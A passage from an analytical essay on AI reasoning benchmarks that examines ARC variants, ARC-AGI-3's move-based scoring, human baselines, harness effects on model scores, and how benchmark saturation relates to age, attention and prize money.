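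The paper also compares the models' answers with their own programs. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so this low figure is almost guaranteed and does little to support the paper's claim that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down. A more informative measure is how often a model made a mistake after writing a correct program. By the paper's counts, GPT-5.4 misjudged about 3% of the pairs it had to classify, but got 18% of its new pairs and 13% of its inversions wrong. MiniMax's error rates were 17%, 22% and 14%. The models do contradict their own correct programs, but much less often than the 21% figure might suggest.

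#### Fifty new puzzles

ARC's training puzzles have been public since 2019, so the researchers also wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC. They judged their difficulty to be between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

| P-ARC | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ARC test | 31 | 45 | 64 | 17 | 24 |
| Definition | 14 | 12 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
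| Classification | 36 | 19 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| Generation | 39 | 42 | 56 | 39 | 23 |
| Editing | 34 | 32 | 58 | 37 | 17 |
| Inversion | 47 | 50 | 71 | 47 | 29 |
| All five | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

Every model did much worse, even on the ordinary test. Memorisation of the old puzzles might explain part of the drop in scores, but the new puzzles are also harder, and nobody has measured how much harder they are for people. The team kept a puzzle if at least one member other than its author could solve it, which shows that the puzzle can be solved but not that it is easy.

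Some P-ARC scores are close to what a model could get without understanding the puzzles. A model that called every pair faulty would pass Classification on 16% of the puzzles, while MiniMax passed on 14% and Gemini on 19%. The models had the most trouble with faulty pairs that people made, accepting 47% to 71% of them as correct. Some of those pairs may follow a different rule that also fits the demonstrations, which would make accepting them reasonable.

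The choice of hidden examples matters for the same reason. When the researchers tested the models' programs for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on a broader set of examples, only about 3% passed. In one puzzle, for example, the original grids were three cells wide, but the broader set allowed other widths and adapted the rule to fit them. The researchers rightly considered this test unfair, because a solver could not have worked out the broader rule from the demonstrations.

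The low reasoning settings may also have lowered the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 37.6% of the old puzzles when it could reason first, but on 21.8% when it could not. More reasoning might therefore reduce the gap further.

### Whether a score predicts other scores

A test has construct validity to the degree that its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that a benchmark's results can mislead researchers and policymakers when its tasks are only weakly linked to that ability. It offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

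One way to check what a high score measures is to compare scores across tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the ideas of *convergent* validity (tests of the same ability give similar results) and *discriminant* validity (tests of different abilities do not) to 56 AI benchmarks. If ARC measures the ability to learn new rules, ARC scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of rule learning than with scores on a history quiz.

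In practice, a new and expensive model usually beats an old one at almost everything, so its scores on the two tests may go together anyway. A simple way to describe this pattern is to give each model a single general score:

score of model i on test j ≈ bⱼ + kⱼ × gᵢ

Here g is the model's general score, b is the score that a model with a g of zero would get on the test, and k is how strongly the test score depends on g. If this formula fits well, the tests share a common factor, and a model's results on a few of them will predict the rest.

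A common factor may reflect something other than general intelligence. Developers of newer models tend to use more data and computing power, and may also do more targeted training for popular benchmarks, all of which can raise many scores together. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding that training on the test task distorts comparisons is a good reason to be careful when interpreting the factor.

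How strongly scores on two tests correlate also depends on which models one compares. Scores on most tests rose between 2020 and 2026, so almost any two tests would appear closely related across models from that period. The correlation can be much weaker among models of similar strength. PotARCin's five models ranked in nearly the same order on the old ARC puzzles as on the new ones (a rank correlation of 0.9), even though their scores fell by 24 to 53 points. Their ordinary ARC scores were a poorer guide to how often they passed all five tests (0.5). Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax, and about as often as Claude. Five models are far too few for a reliable correlation, but they show how a benchmark can predict a model's rank on similar puzzles without predicting its score.

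#### The same format with different ideas

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) kept ARC's grids but based 200 new puzzles on everyday life and science. In one, blue-green cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. The ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the resulting cold water has to fill as many cells as the ice and hot water did together. A solver who sees the resemblance to melting can guess most of the rule.

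Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, with one attempt at each puzzle, and 58% were exactly right. At least two people solved 93.5% of the puzzles. Each model had 12 attempts at each puzzle, over several kinds of prompt, and got credit if any was right. GPT-5.2 solved 48%, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%.

These two models ranked in the opposite order on ARC-AGI-2, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 31%. The reversal may mean that ARC-AGI-2 scores do not carry over even to other puzzles in the same format, but Chen and colleagues left each model at its default reasoning setting, so Claude may have reasoned much less than it did for its ARC-AGI-2 score. One author also graded all the answers by hand. The results are better evidence that the puzzles were hard for these models, at least at those settings, than that Claude is worse than Gemini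 at analogies.

No correlation among language models would apply to small networks such as Cognizant's, which can't answer any question outside ARC's format.

### People take shortcuts too

Defenders of the models can reply that people would also fail many of these checks. Pupils learn to spot types of exam question and often struggle when the wording changes, but we don't usually conclude that they can't reason. In the ConceptARC study, people sometimes gave unintended or incorrect rules for correct answers. In Chen and colleagues' study, a further 10.6% of the human answers followed the right idea but had a small mistake in the grid, so people can also understand a rule and fail to apply it correctly.

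It is fair to object to any study that compares models with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their altered arithmetic questions to people, and PotARCin has no human baseline. An average person might well fail at least one of PotARCin's five tests on many puzzles. Without human results, a low score on these benchmarks can show that a model is unreliable but not that it is less reliable than a person.

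In studies that tested both people and models, people have usually handled such changes better, though the evidence is limited and mostly concerns older models. o3's correct answers came with unintended or incorrect rules about three times as often as people's did. Beger and colleagues also cite experiments with letter puzzles, such as working out what "xyz" becomes if "abc" becomes "abd". GPT-3 matched people on the original puzzles, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that didn't affect people's performance.

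The reply also leaves out our long experience of what people with a given exam result can do, including people who took shortcuts to get it. For example, we can be fairly sure that a pupil who can solve long-division problems can also count and compare two numbers. A model may have an unfamiliar combination of strengths and weaknesses, so we can't assume that its score predicts the same abilities, even if it makes no more mistakes than a person.

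## ARC-AGI-3, March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's benchmark, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March, no model scored even 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard test conditions and 99.9% when the testing software preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next. People disagree about which score describes the model better, and about how much either score depended on training on similar games.

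### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives the solver all the evidence in its demonstrations, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to gather it by making moves and watching what happens. The designers wanted to test four abilities: exploring, working out how the game behaves, working out what counts as winning, and planning the moves needed to win.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, makes a move and sees the result. The game waits between moves, so quick reactions don't help. A move can be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell, though most games use only some of these. A model's prompt includes the goal of winning the game, but no instructions on how to win.

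In the public game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player must discover that the goal is to reproduce the picture in the top left corner, and that this requires lining up the container before dipping it.

Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers tried to require only core knowledge, as in the earlier versions, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They named the games with four-character codes because a descriptive name might reveal the goal.

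The designers also had to prevent players from winning by luck. ARC Prize had run a preview contest in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which moves changed the picture. The runner-up mapped the positions it had reached. Both explored as many moves as they could, hoping to find a winning combination. For the full benchmark, the designers ran random players through each game and aimed for levels that such a player would win less than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted tutorials, and a random player wins the first level of the public game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

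### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many moves a system needs as well as whether it wins. *ARC-AGI-3* gave this formula at launch for each level a system completes:

level score = [ min(1, h / a) ]²

Here h is the human baseline, in moves, and a is the number of moves the system took. Suppose the baseline is 10 moves:

- A system that takes 10 moves scores (10/10)² = 100%.
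- A system that takes 20 moves scores (10/20)² = 25%.
- A system that takes 100 moves scores (10/100)² = 1%.

Squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves penalises trial and error heavily. A model that took ten times as many moves as the human would score 1%, but in official tests ARC Prize stops it at five times the human number to limit the cost. The lowest score for completing a level is therefore 4%, which a model gets if it takes 50 moves where the human took 10.

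The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. The final result is the average over all games. In a six-level game, a system that completes every level in twice the human number of moves scores 25%. A system that matches people on the first five levels but never completes the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. A system can therefore complete every level and still score low because it used more moves than people do.

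Only moves in the game count. A model may reason for as long as it likes before each one.

### Who the human baseline represents

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid participants about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level.

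At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of moves a tester had needed. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level could make up for weaker play on another.

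Suppose ten people complete a level, the second-fastest in 15 moves and the sixth-fastest in 25. ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even, so the new baseline is 25. A model that takes 50 moves would have scored 9% under the old rule and scores 25% under the new one. If only two or three people complete the level, both rules give the same baseline.

ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. The effect on AI was probably small because models were completing few levels. The new rule could add much more to the score of a model that completes most levels but needs more moves than the best testers.

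The often-repeated claim that people score 100% is misleading. The critic momom2 objected that ARC Prize defines the human score as 100% by taking its baseline from people who succeeded, and does not analyse how the average person did. ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games support this objection, since people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, far below the 90% or more that Alberto had said people reliably score.

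As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% is a panel's score. Using the average person as the baseline would not have changed the main finding in March, because the models were nearly 50 points behind that baseline too.

### From below 1% to 81%

These are the scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard testing software. The March scores use the original rule.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
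| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures come from Faisal's report on the ARC Prize results. Rescoring explains very little of the rise. The best launch score changed to 0.51% in a July chart from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presumably because of the new scoring rule.

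A score below 1% is very low even for this formula. A model that completed only the tutorial of each public game, at the human pace, would score about 3.5%. The early models must have failed most of the tutorials or needed far more moves than humans.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often noticed what a single move did without working out what the game was about. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move that one key rotated the container and another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to copy a picture. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it.

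The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory. Knowledge from training sometimes lowered a model's score here, whereas the worry with most of the benchmarks described so far was that it would raise the score without real understanding.

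### What a model may keep between moves

A harness is the testing software around a model. It determines what tools the model has, what it can remember between steps and the format of its input. OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness, rather than any weakness in reasoning, explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score.

OpenAI's models reason in private text before they reply. The standard harness discarded this text after every move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model could still see its recent moves and any short notes it had written in its replies. But if it worked out on move 12 that touching a blue square rotates a block, and didn't put this in its reply, it would have to work it out again on move 13.

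OpenAI repeated the test with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores aren't comparable because Opus 5's came from the semi-private games. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones.

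OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect. In September it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with a new one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
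|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely reported 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the worst scored 96.7%. The adapter also made Astra cheaper to run at every setting. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the 62.7% run cost about $475 per game. A human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

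The bottom row complicates OpenAI's explanation, because if the model did no private reasoning at that setting, preserving the reasoning can't account for a rise of more than 61 points. Compaction, or having more of the earlier conversation available, may have mattered at least as much. Oddly, Astra also did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it put more of its thinking in its replies, which the standard harness does carry forward.

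#### The case for a common interface

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare companies' models, because every model gets the same minimal interface and information. The prompt states that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can write down anything it will need later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

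Astra did take useful notes. In one game it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In another it invented a shorthand for lengthening and shortening coloured bars, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". The standard harness tests how well a model decides what to write down, which is a real skill.

But the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize says that people and AI had the same information, which is true of the instructions but not of what they could remember. For testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, the Provider Adapter is closer to how people played.

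The common interface also hurts models trained to reason privately more than models trained to explain themselves in their replies. According to Faisal, the December scores with the adapter were 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Without the adapter, the two models were 20.5 points apart, so much of the difference on the standard harness seems to come from how they handle notes. Faisal gives no adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, which led on the standard harness.

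An adapter also has a drawback, since ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the company's system carries forward. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, which seems the best solution.

#### General settings and special tools

At launch, ARC Prize planned to use no harness beyond the basic interface for official scores. Chollet revised this policy after OpenAI's July post. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. Models would then run under different settings. He acknowledged that these might be unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

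Special tools are excluded because they can contain much of the solution. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying people's moves. Most cases are less clear. For example, a tool that lets a model search its own history is useful for many tasks, but a developer might design one while studying the benchmark.

Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search the record of what it had seen and done. ARC Prize had asked researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's, but it scored 0% on bp35 both with and without the harness.

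ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over from familiar games to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But tr87 is not one of the three games ARC Prize names as the targets. If the Duke team had not seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which shows uneven transfer rather than none.

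The difficulty of the two games does not seem to explain the difference. Only two of 14 people finished bp35, compared with six of 12 for tr87, but at least ten of the 14 completed six or more of bp35's nine levels, so most people found the early part manageable. The tr87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read a grid of numbers well enough to play, at least in that game.

In Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. The team reported this score itself, and when Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 replayed it and the team kept the higher score. The hidden games might also be harder for Schema. Still, Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% in ARC Prize's test on the semi-private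 games. A score near zero on the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a model can't work out the rules of a game.

### Was it targeted training?

The first big gains came in July 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a year after the public preview of the games. The games suit the kind of automated practice described in the first section, because they run quickly on an ordinary computer and a program can detect when the player completes a level.

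ARC Prize calls such preparation domain-specific overfitting and wants official scores to exclude its effects as far as possible. It can refuse a specialised harness, but it can't inspect how a company trained its model. It originally held that an unaided model's score would show developer-aware generalisation, but in its post on Astra it does not report whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

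The best score rose from 1.5% to 62.7% within about two months, shortly after the full benchmark came out, which could reflect targeted training. It could also reflect general progress, because Astra set records on tests as different as FrontierMath. The Schema result suggests that earlier models may already have had much of the ability, and that later ones may have become better at using it without help. The scores alone don't show how much each of these contributed.

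A model that had practised only on copies of the public ARC-AGI-3 games should have struggled with the hidden ones. ARC Prize published only 25 games and deliberately made the hidden ones different, with little overlap in how they work. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, all of the same kind. Astra's score is therefore better evidence of generalisation than a similar score on ARC-AGI-2, although a developer with a varied enough collection of practice games could still have covered many of the ideas in the hidden games.

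#### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally needed about as few moves as people did. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

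This makes brute force very unlikely, because a system that tried moves at random would need many more than a person. Practice on similar games is still a possible explanation, because someone who had played hundreds of them would also need fewer trial moves than the testers, who were all newcomers.

The comparison also favours the model in one way, because it counts moves and not thinking time. A model can reason at length before each move without lowering its score. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, not for saving moves, and encouraged them to stop after about 20 minutes. For a person in a hurry, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. Astra learned from fewer moves than the typical successful tester, but it didn't necessarily need less effort overall.

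### The contest and ARC-AGI-4

The ARC-AGI-3 contest used the private games, and its rules differed from the official leaderboard's. Entrants could build tools specifically for the games, but their systems had to run offline on one graphics chip within nine hours (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). They also had to publish their code to win a prize.

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December, together with those for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the group behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. Fields Model, which won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize.

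Tufa Labs had also won an interim prize in June with The Duck, a system in which a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and ran Python code as it played, much as in the Duke harness. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools had worsened the model's play, and that the team credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model the game as an image as well as text. The best run of the third-placed entry likewise had most of its extra features switched off. At least in June, entrants gained more from a capable general model than from adding knowledge of the games by hand.

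Like the standard harness, the Duck deleted the oldest messages when it ran out of space. Deleting them can't always be a serious handicap, although a model that can run code has other ways to store what it learns.

The winning score of 72.56% is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard harness, but the two are not comparable because they come from different sets of games and the contest entry had tools that the official test forbids. The entrants also spent months preparing for these games, so their score is not evidence of developer-aware generalisation. It does show that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 while running on a single chip with openly available software.

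Alexis Fox of the Duke team and her co-authors won first place in a separate competition for papers. Their method gives a model a complete record of the game and lets it search the record with code.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It wants the new tasks to require ideas that nobody has had before, rather than the discovery of rules a designer wrote. In its September post on Astra, it acknowledged that the ARC-AGI-3 games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and said it was looking for ways to test open-ended innovation. Such tasks may be much harder to mark, because a program can count moves but can't easily determine whether an idea is new.

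## How long hard benchmarks last, and how much attention explains

Models took more than eight years to reach 90% on the Winograd schemas. A model beat the average tester on ARC-AGI-3 five months after the benchmark's launch. Models have clearly improved, but a benchmark's lifetime also depends on what score counts as solving it and how many people are trying to solve it.

The table below uses two thresholds, the average person's score and 85%. "At most" means that a model had passed the threshold by then and may have done so earlier.

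| Benchmark | Released | Time to the average person's score | Time to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | two points short after 8 years (90.1%) | over 8 years |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 60 months | 61 months |
| GPQA | November 2023 | none (GPT-4 beat educated outsiders at release) | at most 34 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | no human baseline | not reached after 20 months (65.0%) |
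| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 11 months | at most 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | no human baseline | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 5 months | not reached after 8 months (81.2%) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | 5 months | 5 months |

The third column is approximate because some of the human scores come from public items, while the model scores come from hidden ones. Nobody has measured the average person's score on Humanity's Last Exam or Tier 4, but it would presumably be close to zero, and models would have exceeded it when the benchmarks launched.

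An 85% score also means different things on different tests. Someone who guesses when they don't know the answer can score 85% on the Winograd schemas by knowing 70% of the answers, because guessing gets half of the rest right. On GPQA, which has four options per question, they would need to know 80%. On Humanity's Last Exam, 85% may be out of reach. If the organisers' estimated error rate of 18% for some science subjects held for the whole exam, a solver who answered every question correctly would score 82%.

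Small changes to the passing score can greatly change how long a benchmark counts as unsolved. At 80% instead of 85%, ARC-AGI-2 would have lasted 11 months, because Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3 would count as passed on the standard harness too, after eight months.

### Sixty-one months or six

ARC-AGI-1 came out in November 2019, and o3-preview passed 85% on 20 December 2024, 61 months later. That was six months after ARC Prize launched its million-dollar contest on 11 June 2024. ARC looks very hard for machines if we count from its release, but the six months after the contest began suggest that it had been neglected.

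The six-month figure is the weaker of the two. The 2020 contest drew 913 teams, so if we had decided beforehand to count from the first contest with, say, at least 500 teams, the lifetime would have been more than four years. The result that ends the six months came from o3-preview, which was not a contest entry, so the contest may have had little to do with it. The systems that competed for the prize reached 55.5%, and no contest entry ever scored 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

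The two counts are almost the same for the later versions, because ARC Prize opened a contest in the month it released each one. Comparing 61 months for the first version with five for the third exaggerates how much faster progress has become, because few people worked on ARC for long periods of those 61 months.

### Two surveys of many benchmarks

Seven famous benchmarks are a small and unusual sample. Two groups of researchers have looked at larger ones.

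Akhtar and colleagues first published their study in February 2026. Their saturation index measures how closely a benchmark's top five scores bunch together. They collected the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that AI companies had published since January 2022, and added some widely cited ones. From these, they kept the 60 that used only text, had clear scoring rules and had reasonably current results.

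Older benchmarks were a little more saturated. The index was high or very high for 42.9% of those released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects when the researchers considered many properties together.

The true effect of age may be larger than this. A benchmark taken from the companies' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and companies tend to drop tests that their models have passed. Old benchmarks that saturated quickly may therefore be missing from the sample. Age also reflects both the time developers have had to practise for a test and the general improvement of AI over that time. Akhtar and colleagues favour practice as the explanation but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause.

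The effect of test size is partly built into the index, which divides the gap between scores by an uncertainty that shrinks as the test grows. In the first section's example, where the best model scored 90% and the fifth scored 85%, the index was 0.79 for a test of 400 items. With the same scores on 10,000 items, it would be 0.32. A larger test can separate models better, but it won't necessarily take longer to solve.

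Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation, though the sample had only four private benchmarks. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and the researchers gave ARC-AGI as an example of one that remained unsaturated. Five months later, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Experts may simply write harder questions, in which case models start with lower scores on their tests but don't necessarily improve more slowly once scores begin to rise.

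Deveci and Ataman's November 2025 survey used scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and counted a benchmark as passed once any model reached 80%. Models had passed 27 of the 52 benchmarks, and most of those 27 tested common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Models had done less well on programming and on tasks such as using tools.

Of the 25 benchmarks that models had not yet passed, 15 came from 2025, eight from 2024, and two from earlier years (ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which test video understanding). Deveci and Ataman overstate their result when they conclude that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025. Even if all 27 passed benchmarks were released before 2025, models had yet to pass 10 of the 37 from that period, or more than a quarter. The conclusion does hold for benchmarks released before 2024, of which only the two video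 benchmarks remained.

Age matters much more in this survey than in Akhtar and colleagues' study. One reason is that a best-ever score can only rise, while the gap between the top five models can widen again when a much better model comes out. Another is that companies have little reason to adopt a new benchmark that their models already pass, so recent tests in company reports will mostly be unsolved.

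### Why citations and saturation rise together

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more citations were more saturated on average, as we would expect if attention made benchmarks saturate sooner. But age could also explain this correlation, because a benchmark's citations and models' scores on it both tend to rise over time.

Citations can predict saturation perfectly without affecting it if both rise steadily with a benchmark's age. Suppose every benchmark gains 100 citations a year and its saturation index rises by 0.05 a year, however often it is cited. A two-year-old benchmark might then have 200 citations and an index of 0.5, and a six-year-old one 600 citations and an index of 0.7. One can check whether age explains the link by comparing benchmarks of the same age.

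When Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Saturation was even more weakly related to how fast a benchmark gained citations and to how often companies reported it.

Attention may still have an effect, since a measured correlation of 0.22 across about 60 benchmarks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.45. Citations are also a poor measure of effort, because most people who cite a benchmark never try to beat it. Contest records are more direct evidence, and ARC has several years of them.

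### Prize money and teams for ARC

| Year | Benchmark | Prize money | Teams | Best score on private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | $20,000 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2022 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 | not given | no higher than 31% |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | $100,000 | not given | 33% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | over $1 million | 1,430 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | at least $135,000 paid out | 1,455 | 24.0% |
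| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | share of $2 million | 3,543 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | share of $2 million | 4,923 | 72.56% |

*ARC-AGI-3* and Chollet and colleagues' 2024 report give the prize money for the early contests, but not the number of teams in the two that Lab42 ran in 2022 and 2023. Faisal reports 8,466 teams for 2026, counting teams that entered both contests, such as Fields Model, twice. Paper submissions for ARC Prize's awards grew even faster, from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026.

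Entrants could expect to earn less than the advertised prizes. In 2024, the $600,000 Grand Prize required a score of 85%, and only $125,000 was guaranteed for the best entries and papers. In 2026, ARC Prize guaranteed to award the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize, which may partly explain why so many more teams entered.

Team numbers also leave out some of the most important attention. An AI company that assigns ten engineers to ARC isn't counted, although a student who submits a slightly altered copy of someone else's program counts as one team. By the end of 2024, seven well-funded startups had told the organisers that they were shifting priorities to ARC, and several large companies had started work on it internally. In 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models.

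### Did ARC stand because few people tried?

One view is that ARC-AGI-1 stayed unsolved until 2024 mainly because hardly anyone worked on it. If so, extra effort should have raised scores even with old tools. If progress instead depended on better models, new models should have scored higher even when nobody had adapted them to ARC. If it depended on a new idea, scores should have risen once somebody had the idea, even with older models and cheap hardware.

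These explanations overlap, because more people working on a problem tend to have more ideas. But some of the evidence can distinguish between them.

#### The jump after June 2024

The best contest score rose by 13 points in the four years before the 2024 prize and by 22 points in the five months after its launch. Attention may explain the faster rise, but so may better models, and the jump alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and Greenblatt and Berman built their systems on these two models.

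The contestant alijs reached 40% in 2024 with brute-force search alone, twice what the 2020 winner scored with the same general approach. This is a cleaner test of the effect of attention, because better language models can't explain the gain. People had improved the grid operations since 2020, notably Michael Hodel, who published his own set, and one would expect that kind of progress from more hours of work. The 2020 entries' pooled score of 49% also suggests that more work could raise scores without better language models.

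So a lack of effort probably held ARC scores down, at least up to about 40%. Nobody has shown that more effort on brute-force search would have raised them to 85%.

#### Small networks that people could have afforded earlier

The small networks trained only on ARC are the most striking evidence that progress on the benchmark did not have to wait for huge models. Vakde trained one in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card, for 67 cents, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. Cognizant got about the same score in 17 minutes with a fast version of its network, and about 76% in just over four hours with the full version. Even if a 2019 chip were 20 times slower, the longer run would have taken less than four days.

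Cost was therefore not the obstacle, but a lack of ideas may have been. Chollet and colleagues report that 913 teams took part in the 2020 contest and that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The teams could have afforded a small network, but they lacked later designs. Vakde's network, for example, tracks each cell's position with a version of rotary embeddings, which researchers introduced in 2021.

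AlexNot, the program without a neural network, did much better on ARC-AGI-2 than the 2020 winner, which raises a similar question. Case and Danger put its running cost at $0.000035 per task, so an ordinary computer from 2020 could have run it. But they wrote it after six years of published work on ARC, with help from the Claude models on the code and research.

These results rule out a lack of money or computing power as the main reason ARC stayed unsolved for so long. They can't show whether more people working on ARC in 2020 would have found the same designs. Most of the scores are also self-reported and come from public tasks, which were easier than the private ones.

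#### Prizes that changed little

Lab42's two contests each offered five times as much money as the 2020 contest, but the best score rose only from 31% to 33%. The 31% came from combining the top two entries of 2020. If money and publicity were enough, the score should have risen more. But we don't know how many teams entered, so we can't tell whether the prizes failed to attract people or attracted people who then made little progress.

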